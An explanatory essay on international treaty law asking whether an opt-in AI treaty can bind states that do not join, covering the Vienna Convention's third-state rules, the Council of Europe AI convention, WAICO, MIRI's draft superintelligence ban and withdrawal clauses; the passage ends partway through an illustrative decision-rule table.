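# Can an Opt-In AI Treaty Bind States That Do Not Join?

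## The rule that a treaty binds only states that consent

The world has no international legislature, so states make most written international law by concluding treaties with one another. Each state decides whether to join a treaty, including one on artificial intelligence (AI). If a state does not join an AI treaty, the treaty's limits and reporting duties do not apply to it.

For many subjects, the consent rule does little harm. An extradition treaty works well enough between the countries that want one. AI may be different. Some governments and researchers fear that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could cause damage far beyond the country that built it, and that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could endanger everyone. If they are right, a treaty that restrains fifty states may fail because a fifty-first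 stays out. Members can put pressure on a state outside the treaty through trade restrictions, control over computer chips and, in the extreme, military force. But they start from a strict rule on what a treaty can do to a state that has not joined.

The rule's main written source is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out rules for treaties. It defines a "party" as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State", or non-party.

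### How a state becomes a party

States make treaties in stages, and a state can stop at any of them. Negotiators first settle the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Even a state that voted for the text is bound by the treaty only if it consents separately, in whatever form the treaty prescribes.

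Signing a treaty is sometimes enough to bind a state, but many treaties also require ratification, the formal act by which a state that has signed consents to the treaty's duties. Many constitutions also use the word "ratification" for a vote in parliament, which causes confusion. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), prepared for the Vienna conference by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, distinguishes the two. A parliamentary vote has domestic effect, but the state consents internationally when its government exchanges its instrument of ratification with the other states, notifies them of it, or deposits it with the treaty's depositary (the state or organization that keeps the papers). If the government takes none of these steps, the state remains a non-party even if parliament approved the treaty.

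A state that did not sign can join later by accession, if the treaty allows this or all the parties agree. The general law does not require the members of an AI treaty to let other states join later.

Even a state that has consented is not a party until the treaty enters into force. The treaty can set a date for this or a required number of ratifications. If it sets neither, and the negotiating states agree on nothing else, it enters into force only once all of them have consented, so any state negotiating an AI treaty drafted this way could block it. The Vienna Convention required thirty-five ratifications or accessions and entered into force on 27 January 1980. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, a register of who has joined, Argentina signed on the first day, 23 May 1969, and ratified in 1972, more than seven years before the convention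 took effect. Afghanistan also signed on the first day but has taken no further step. Bahrain acceded in September 2025.

Afghanistan is thus a signatory but not a party. A signatory's one limited duty, under Article 18, is to refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified the treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, as long as the wait is not unduly long. In the International Law Commission's draft, the duty began when a state agreed to enter into negotiations, and it covered acts merely "tending to frustrate" the treaty's object. The final text included neither provision, so a government can negotiate an AI treaty and keep building AI in the meantime without breaching Article 18.

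How much the article would restrain a government that had signed depends on the treaty's purpose. If a treaty capped training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, a signatory that rushed through one run above the cap might argue that the treaty would still work. That argument is weaker if the treaty exists to stop anyone from ever building a certain kind of system, because a single run could then defeat its purpose. In either case, the signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

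### Articles 34 to 37, step by step

Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights "for a third State without its consent". Lawyers know this rule by the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* (agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties). The International Law Commission traced the maxim to Roman law but based the international rule on the sovereignty and independence of states. Its members disagreed about whether a treaty can by itself give rights to non-parties, but they reported "complete agreement" that a treaty never by itself imposes obligations on them.

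An outsider can still choose to take on a duty from a treaty it has not joined. Article 35 requires that the parties intend the provision to establish that duty and that the outsider expressly accept it in writing. (The commission's draft required only express acceptance; the words "in writing" came later.) The commission saw these two steps as a second, collateral agreement between the parties and the outsider, which is the basis of the outsider's duty. Neither silence nor conduct satisfies Article 35. For example, a state that stays below other countries' compute cap for years because it cannot get the chips has not accepted a duty to do so.

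The rule for rights is less strict than the rule for obligations, because a state can always decline a right. Under Article 36 the parties must again intend to confer the right, whether on one state, a group or all states, but the law then presumes the outsider's assent unless something indicates the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise. The commission had in mind treaties that open international rivers, canals and straits to the ships of every nation. An AI treaty could similarly give every state a right to warnings about dangerous incidents. A state that uses such a right must meet the conditions attached to it, so the parties could reserve the warnings for states that report their own incidents. This would give the parties little influence over an outsider that dislikes the conditions, since it can do without the warnings.

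The commission also distinguished a right from a mere benefit. If the parties' restraint makes the world safer, a non-party benefits too, but it has no legal claim to that restraint, and Article 36 attaches no conditions to the benefit.

Under Article 37, once a state outside the treaty has accepted a duty, neither it nor the parties can revoke or modify the duty alone, unless they have agreed otherwise. The parties can take back a right without the outside state's consent, unless they clearly meant the right to last until that state agreed to give it up. A government that accepts a compute cap by letter, thinking this binds it less than membership would, could therefore find the cap harder to escape than if it had joined a treaty with an exit clause.

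Some members of the International Law Commission wanted a further category for treaties that set up a regime valid for all states. They cited agreements that neutralize or demilitarize a territory, including the then recent Antarctic Treaty. The commission left the idea out because it doubted that such a rule would win general acceptance. Article 38 still leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule could come to bind states outside the treaty as customary international law, the unwritten law that grows from general state practice.

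The remaining exception, Article 75, preserves any obligation that arises for an aggressor state from measures taken under the UN Charter in response to its aggression. Several governments had pointed out that a defeated aggressor may have to accept treaty terms it never chose. Members of the commission tied the exception to the Charter because they worried that a state might label a rival an aggressor simply to escape inconvenient treaties. The exception offers little to an AI coalition, meaning the parties to a treaty when they act together towards non-parties, because a government that trains a large model on its own territory may be reckless but has not attacked anyone. The coalition also cannot obtain consent by force, since a treaty is void if it is procured by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles.

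### Switzerland and the Treaty of Versailles

The rule helped to settle a dispute over customs posts near Geneva. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 required France and Sardinia to keep their customs lines back from the Swiss border, which created several free zones, including the District of Gex and part of Upper Savoy. Sardinia's territory there later became French, so the zones were all on the French side. The signatories of the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace treaty with Germany, declared in Article 435 that these arrangements were "no longer consistent with present conditions" and left France and Switzerland to agree on the zones' future.

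Switzerland was not a party to the Versailles treaty, but France had sought its consent to Article 435 beforehand. In a note of 5 May 1919, the Swiss government acquiesced in the article's wording but warned that this was not agreement to abolish the zones. France later moved its customs line up to the border and argued that Article 435 had ended the old treaties.

The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In the *Case of the Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), the court found that Article 435 did not abolish the zones. It added that, whatever the article meant, it was "not binding upon Switzerland, who is not a Party to that Treaty", except as far as Switzerland had accepted it. Only the note of 5 May determined the extent of that acceptance. A French note dated thirteen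 days later could not extend it, because the acceptance was a unilateral act by Switzerland. The court ordered France, by six votes to five, to withdraw its customs line by 1 January 1934.

The case is a limited precedent for AI. The judges had already sided with Switzerland on the wording, so the passage on consent was an additional ground. Switzerland was also defending rights it held under older treaties, whereas a state that builds AI outside a treaty would be defending its freedom to act. But the International Law Commission relied on the passage when it drafted what became Article 35, and it had other decisions to the same effect. In a case about the River Oder, the same court refused to treat the Barcelona Convention of 1921, a general multilateral treaty on waterways, as binding on Poland, which was not a party. An AI agreement would probably be closer to that situation, a broad treaty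 with one holdout, than to the Swiss case.

In the Geneva judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice also considered whether a treaty can give rights to an outside state. It held that an intention to create an actual right "cannot be lightly presumed" just because the treaty's terms favour that state, though the parties are free to create one. Three judges dissented from that last point, but the disagreement did not concern duties.

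### States outside the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, so under Article 34 its own rules, including Article 34, cannot bind states that never joined it. The United States is one of those states. It signed on 24 April 1970, and in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), President Richard Nixon urged senators to consent to ratification. The Senate had not consented by the time the American Society of International Law published its *Benchbook on International Law* (2014).

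The rule does not depend on the convention, because it is older. The judges in the Oder and Geneva cases applied it decades before 1969, and the International Law Commission found "almost universal agreement" on it when it began drafting the rule. Article 4 of the convention leaves in place any rule that applies to treaties independently of the convention. According to ASIL, the US State Department regards many of the convention's provisions as customary law. Its statement does not list them, but it would be odd for a government to leave out Article 34, which contains this rule, since denying the rule would invite other states to legislate for it.

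The legal argument for the rule rests on the equality of states. Schweisfurth (1985) argues in *International Treaties and Third States* that, in a society of equal states, a power of some states to prescribe conduct for others by treaty would openly contradict their equality and independence. Suppose states A and B could make a treaty forbidding C to train large models. C and D are their equals, so they could make a treaty requiring A to hand over its chips. Either every state would be bound by every other state's treaties, with no way to settle conflicts among them, or A and B would have a power that C and D lack, and the four would not be equal.

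The argument holds however dangerous C's conduct is and however many states oppose it. A treaty among 190 states gives them no more power over the last holdout than a treaty between two. This is a drawback of the rule, and it could be a serious one for a technology with global risks.

### Four meanings of "bind"

People may mean different things when they ask whether an AI treaty can "bind" a non-party, and the law of treaties addresses only one of those meanings. Lawyers usually mean placing a legal duty on the state, so that if it acts otherwise it breaks the law and is legally responsible to the states it has wronged. Under Articles 34 and 35, a treaty alone cannot impose such a duty without the state's consent.

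The parties may instead change the state's incentives. If staying out costs a government access to a market or a supply of chips, it may keep below the compute cap even though no law requires it to. Article 34 does not prevent this, because the parties change only their own conduct, not the outsider's legal duties. Other agreements, such as trade agreements, may restrict what the parties can do.

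A state that stays outside a treaty may owe a member state nothing, but a company that does business in both countries still has to obey the member's national law. The Vienna Convention gives little guidance on how treaties affect companies and people. The International Law Commission left out any provision on treaties that create duties or rights for individuals, after its members disagreed over whether the subject belonged in the law of treaties.

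Finally, someone can physically stop the state, for example by disabling the data center where it trains its models. This may end the training run, but it places no duty on anyone, and the rules on the use of force determine whether it is lawful.

A small example shows how narrow the legal question is. A and B ratify a treaty that forbids the training of any model with more than 10^26 operations, and the treaty enters into force between them. C joined the talks but never signed. Its national laboratory then trains a model with ten times that amount. C has not breached the treaty, and A and B have no right under it to demand that C stop. With slightly different facts the answer changes:

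| What C did before the training run | What C has breached |
|---|---|
| Took part in the talks and did not sign | Nothing under the treaty |
| Signed, and has neither ratified nor announced that it will not | Not the cap itself, but possibly the duty in Article 18, if the run defeats the treaty's object and purpose |
| Accepted the cap in writing, where A and B meant it to extend to C | The collateral agreement under Article 35 |
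| Became a party | The treaty |

Even in the first row, C may have broken an earlier treaty with A, a customary rule, or an order of the UN Security Council. A and B would have to establish that breach independently of the compute treaty.

A and B are still bound by the cap, because Article 26 requires them to perform their treaty in good faith. C's run does not release them unless the treaty provides for that or another ground in the law of treaties applies. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party in respect of its own territory unless the parties intend otherwise, so a company from A that rents computers in C may escape the cap. A and B can close that gap by drafting the treaty to cover their companies abroad. They do not need C's consent to do this, because the duty to control those companies would fall on A and B.

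## Opt-in, sovereignty and withdrawal clauses in AI agreements

A state that joins an AI treaty may still take on few obligations. The treaty can let each member choose how far its obligations extend, and it can exclude the subjects that governments guard most closely, such as defence. Most treaties also let members withdraw. Drafters include these clauses because governments may refuse to join without them, but each one narrows the difference between parties and non-parties.

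### The Council of Europe convention and private companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). It opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. Parties must take measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their "lifecycle", from design to retirement. The convention sets no limit on computing power.

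Article 3 divides AI activities according to who carries them out. Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. Under paragraph 1(b), each party must also "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other companies. It declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

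The convention thus contains an opt-in clause, which binds a party only if the party separately accepts it. A party that chooses "other appropriate measures" still has a duty, but a weak one. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party does not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite a code of conduct that its AI companies had signed. The drafters expected such governments to develop their approach over time but set no deadline.

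The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, PACE welcomed the finished draft but regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's treatment of the two groups to the setting in which states negotiated it. The gap is large for frontier AI because private companies build most of the leading systems.

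Only three of the signatories had made declarations by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*:

| Signatory | How it will deal with private companies | Territory |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (on signing, 2024) | Will apply Chapters II to VI | No declaration |
| Ukraine (on signing, 2025) | Will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not name | Excludes territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control |
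| EU (on ratifying, 2026) | Will apply Chapters II to VI by implementing its AI Act, to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU | Wherever the EU treaties apply, within the EU's powers |

Norway's declaration is the broadest, a single sentence with no qualification. The EU accepted the same chapters but committed itself to little beyond its AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier. If it later repealed much of that law, it might come into conflict with its own declaration, although it could then amend it. Ukraine's choice leaves open whether its companies will face any binding rule. Norway and Ukraine have not ratified, so for now their declarations are only statements of intent.

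### Security, research and defence

The rest of Article 3 excludes much of what a treaty on dangerous AI would need to cover. "Matters relating to national defence" fall outside the convention altogether. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organization's work.

The national security exclusion is narrower. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, including those carried out by private contractors. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights treaties. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still applies to the civilian ones. It also applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

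Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply, and the explanatory report extends this to its design and development. The convention can therefore cover how a company built a model, but generally only after the company releases it. A laboratory that trained a very capable model and kept it for further research could argue that the convention did not yet apply.

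These limits make sense in a human rights treaty whose sponsor has no mandate over defence. They would be a poor fit for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because it would not cover the secret military projects that a government might fear its rivals are running.

A federal government may also reserve the right to accept the convention only as far as its constitutional division of powers allows. It must still apply the convention to itself, but on matters that belong to its constituent states, it need only inform them of the provisions, with its favourable opinion, and encourage them to act. This is the only reservation the convention permits, and the United States and Canada, both federations, could use it if they ratify.

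### A treaty that is not yet in force

Signing has gone much faster than ratifying. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so descriptions of it as in force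 in 2026 are wrong. The convention has no parties yet, and the EU, though it has ratified, will become one only when the convention enters into force.

Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations can sign the convention. Any other state can join only after the convention is in force and only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it would need every party's approval to join.

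The convention's only provision for states that stay outside it is in Article 25, which encourages parties to help these states act consistently with the convention and join it, and to include them, where appropriate, when exchanging information about AI risks. The article does not give non-parties a right to this help or call for parties to put pressure on them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

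China has sponsored an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 states signed it there on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also named Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counted ten African and twelve Asian signatories.

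Eight more governments, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members. That day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify the agreement, after its legislature had approved it, and invited more countries to join (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026).

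In its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, China emphasized respect for national sovereignty and equality and said each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Taken strictly, that principle rules out a common cap on training, because a cap is meant to stop states from developing AI as they see fit.

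China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarizes the signed agreement as committing the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and ethical AI and wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's aims. These are tasks for the organization and do not require member governments to stop doing anything. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties. In November, the Chinese spokesman emphasized practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South.

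A state can sign both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement, as Georgia has, and the two seem unlikely to place conflicting demands on its AI policy. So far, neither agreement includes both China and the United States, the two countries that lead in frontier AI. China has not signed the convention, and none of these accounts lists the United States among WAICO's founders.

Governments have also issued political calls, which are not legally binding. Norway and Finland made one in September 2026. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). Signing either call does not make a government party to a treaty, and a government that later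 ignores its promise faces political consequences at most.

### A draft that would ban superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with far heavier duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

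They conclude that the halt must cover every country because developers in non-party states could otherwise catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two powers would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other states with power over AI development could be added later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and check compliance. Member governments would find the AI chips on their territory, move them into monitored facilities and track newly made ones. The draft also restricts chip exports and some research.

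Two compute thresholds determine what a member may train:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) | No approval or monitoring |

Many existing models were trained with more computation than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Members could keep using existing AI, but they could not train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable each year.

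The thresholds could change after the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues want few parties to control such changes so that the coalition can respond quickly. By joining, a smaller state would therefore accept both today's limits and any lower ones later set by a council on which it might have no seat. It would give up much more sovereignty than anything in the Council of Europe convention requires, since an amendment to that convention enters into force only when every party has accepted it.

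Article I of the draft requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, the measures that other parties take to prevent superintelligence in non-parties. Suppose states A and B have joined but B's ally C has not. If A restricts chip sales to C, B may stay passive, but it may not undermine the restriction by reselling chips to C. The clause is compatible with the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for non-parties, because the duty falls on B. By the same rule, A gains no new right against C. If a measure would have been unlawful without the treaty, B's promise to help does not make it lawful.

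### How a party becomes a non-party

A state that has joined a treaty can become an outsider by withdrawing. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Withdrawal normally releases the state from any further duty to perform the treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

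Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments will want a withdrawal clause in an AI treaty because their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than their views in other fields. A government with no lawful exit may refuse to join, or may join and cheat. The other parties need enough notice of a withdrawal to respond before the departing state starts a large training run.

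Arms control treaties often settle this with a "supreme interests" clause. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country. MIRI's draft uses nearly the same words in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, published on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence. The exit terms differ mostly in what they demand of the departing state:

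| Treaty or proposal | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Duties before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None needed | Three months, then until the first day of the next month | None |
| NPT | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | Three months | Explain the events to the other parties and the UN Security Council |
| MIRI draft | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | 12 months | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and other key equipment |
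| Finke's proposal | Extraordinary events | Four months | Not specified |

North Korea is the best-known case of a disputed exit. It gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea's first nuclear weapon test, in 2006, breached the NPT only if the withdrawal was invalid and North Korea was still a party. The Security Council later imposed sanctions under its own powers, which apply whether or not the withdrawal was valid.

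The dispute exposes a weakness in such clauses. The departing state itself decides whether its supreme interests are in danger, and Article X names no court to review that decision. Other states can object to the reasons or the length of the notice, but by then the programme may be well advanced. A state could exploit the same ambiguity to pursue an AI project, perhaps over a much shorter period.

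Unlimited duration does not protect a treaty from withdrawal. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date. According to the commentary on the clause in *If Anyone Builds It*, the United States left in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

### Twelve months or four

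MIRI's draft allows withdrawal but is designed to stop states from using it to build superintelligence. During the 12-month notice period, the departing state must cooperate with the draft's oversight agency, the ISIA, which certifies that the state will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must either transfer its covered chip clusters and equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines abroad, to ISIA-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawal, it remains subject to Article XII, the draft's clause on sabotage and force, if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

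A former party is in a different legal position from a state that never joined, because it accepted the exit terms when it ratified. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to regulate the consequences of withdrawal. If a former party keeps its chips past the deadline, the other parties can accuse it of breaking a promise that a state outside the treaty never made.

The withdrawal clause could discourage states from joining. Suppose a government with a large chip industry is unsure whether the treaty will last. If it joins and later withdraws, it must give up the industry's most valuable machines. If it never joins, it may face sanctions or worse, but it has no duty to surrender the machines. The clause also depends on cooperation from a state that is leaving, possibly because it wants to race. If that state refuses, the remaining parties have only the measures they would use against any other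 holdout.

Finke reaches a much shorter notice period by considering a threat from outside the treaty. He assumes that the NATO states and China have accepted a cap on training compute, but a weaker state has not joined. That state then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data center. The parties should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data center of about one gigawatt is 12 months, but the fastest completed buildout so far took around four months, and Finke bases the notice period on the four-month figure. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites have a longer notice period.

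Suppose the outsider breaks ground on 1 January and a party gives notice the same day. With four months' notice, both can train at the start of May. With 12 months' notice, the party must respect the cap until the following January, by which time the outsider will have had eight months to use its data center. Under the MIRI draft, the party would also have lost its chips by then, so it could not catch up by withdrawing and would have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider.

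The shorter period gives the remaining parties only four months' warning when a member leaves to race ahead, and a cap on training does not stop that member from building data centers during the notice period. Finke acknowledges that the figure would change if construction times fell or if the parties could reliably monitor or prevent the growth of computing power outside the treaty. His calculation fits an agreement with weak control over chips, whereas MIRI's 12-month period relies on an agency being able to find and remove them.

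### Changed circumstances

A party that cannot use a withdrawal clause, or cannot wait out the notice period, might turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. This allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change "radically" transforms the extent of the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach.

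In Finke's view, a likely case for applying Article 62 to an AI treaty would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. The argument seems weaker than he suggests. The parties could hardly call the outsider's progress unforeseen if their treaty, like MIRI's draft, contained clauses about non-parties. Their obligations would also stay the same, since a party barred from training above 10^24 FLOP would still be barred after the outsider caught up. Complying would be more burdensome, but Article 62 concerns the extent of the obligations, not how hard they are to bear.

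Careful drafting could strengthen the claim. The treaty might state that each party accepts the cap on the condition that no outsider trains above it, or it might expressly list such a run as a ground for suspending the cap. Either clause would reassure states that fear being left behind, but it would also let a single non-party trigger the treaty's collapse.

### Whether weaker duties bring in more states

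Light duties should make it easier to join, and WAICO fits that expectation, with 38 founding members in under four months. The Council of Europe convention fits it less well. It gives states a choice over how they cover companies and has exclusions for defence and research, yet six of the eleven states outside the Council that helped to negotiate it had not signed after two years: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. The Paris Call created no legal duties and attracted only six countries.

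The NPT is evidence to the contrary, since nearly every state has joined it even though parties without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections. Finke attributes this willingness to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war, and expects governments equally worried about AI to care less about preserving their sovereignty. Comparing so few agreements cannot isolate the effect of weak duties, because the agreements also differ in their benefits, sponsors and eligible members. WAICO, for instance, offers developing countries help with AI, which may attract them whatever the duties are.

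Suppose a government's defence laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. The Council of Europe convention would not cover the run, even if the government were a party to it. If the government belonged to WAICO, nothing in the organization's announced aims would forbid the run. Under MIRI's draft, the run would be ten times over the limit and a clear breach. Joining the first two agreements would therefore leave the government about as free to build dangerous AI as it was before.

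The number of members is a poor measure of how much a treaty restrains AI development. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so a strict treaty between those two would limit more of it than a permissive treaty among a hundred states without large data centers. However, no government has signed MIRI's strict draft, and even if both powers did, a new frontier developer could still emerge outside the treaty.

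States could start with light duties and strengthen them later. The Council of Europe convention is a "framework" that further instruments may supplement. But every party must accept an amendment, so a single member can block it. The others would then need a separate agreement, which would bind only those that joined it. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to the ban they propose. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it becomes that AI chips will spread and that new suppliers will make them harder to track.

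## Why a state would stay out and develop AI anyway

A government might stay out of an AI treaty because it wants to build frontier AI itself. It might want military or economic advantage, distrust its rivals or doubt the danger. It might also resent rules that the leading AI powers wrote, or hope to attract companies and researchers that the treaty drives out of member states. A coalition has less to fear from governments that would stay out without planning to build anything dangerous, perhaps because they have no large data centers or do not want to pay for inspections.

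### What governments have said

The United States and China both voice concern about AI while racing to build more powerful models, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Under the plan, the government's AI testing center, CAISI, evaluates frontier models from China. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center also assesses the state of international competition and helps to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

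President Donald Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' "Trump says AI risks can be managed..." (November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026).

China stressed national sovereignty in its proposal for WAICO. McBride and Thierer (2025) note in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that China also declined to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI after an international conference.

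Governments without leading AI companies have a different complaint. McBride and Thierer report that the EU wants "digital sovereignty" and that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has called for more AI development in Europe. They also cite Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, who expects countries that cannot adopt AI to fall further and further behind. None of this is a refusal to join a treaty, but it suggests how a strict cap might look to countries other than the United States and China. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train a new rival to the best existing models, many of them American or Chinese. The two powers would give up the chance to extend their lead, but other countries might mainly notice that they could no longer catch up.

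These statements are imperfect evidence of motive, because a government that wants AI for its armed forces has little reason to say so when it turns down a treaty.

### The Lawfare case against AI safety treaties

In January 2025, four months after the United States signed the Council of Europe convention, policy researchers McBride and Thierer made the case for American refusal in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security. They argue that the United States leads in AI and will gain the most from it, so other countries would use any binding limit on American companies to catch up with or overtake them. They also doubt AI's dangers, citing research suggesting that fears for democracy are overblown and that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

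They add three practical objections:

- Governments cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, since people disagree about it even within one country. A limit on AI might also restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.
- Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, expensive or hard to move. To monitor AI they would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which companies have already refused to the first AI safety institutes.
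- States cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and in the authors' view a safety agreement would never bind illiberal ones.

The objection about values has some force against a broad treaty like the Council of Europe's, but less against a compute cap, because two governments can count arithmetic operations without agreeing on what is fair. The strength of the monitoring objection also depends on the treaty's design. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies mostly on tracking chips, which are physical and expensive, but it also restricts research, which is much harder to observe.

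A Chinese official who read the essay could apply the argument about cheating to the United States and conclude that Americans do not intend to accept limits, so China should keep building. Each government's distrust would then give the other a reason to distrust it. McBride and Thierer see this as a reason to stay ahead, but staying ahead makes sense only if the leader can build the technology without being harmed by it.

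### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how these motives combine. Suppose that a state builds if

p(B − qH) > S + M

Here p is the chance that the state finishes the system, B is what it gains if it does, q is the chance that a finished system causes a disaster, and H is the state's own loss in that disaster. A state that builds also incurs S, the penalty for staying out of the treaty, and gives up M, the value of membership. The numbers below are illustrative, with B = 100 and H = 300.

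| Situation | p | q | p(B − qH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable state that thinks disaster unlikely | 0.8 | 0.1 | 56 |
| The same state without enough chips or experts | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14 |
| A capable state that thinks disaster fairly likely | 0.8 | 0.4 | −16 |

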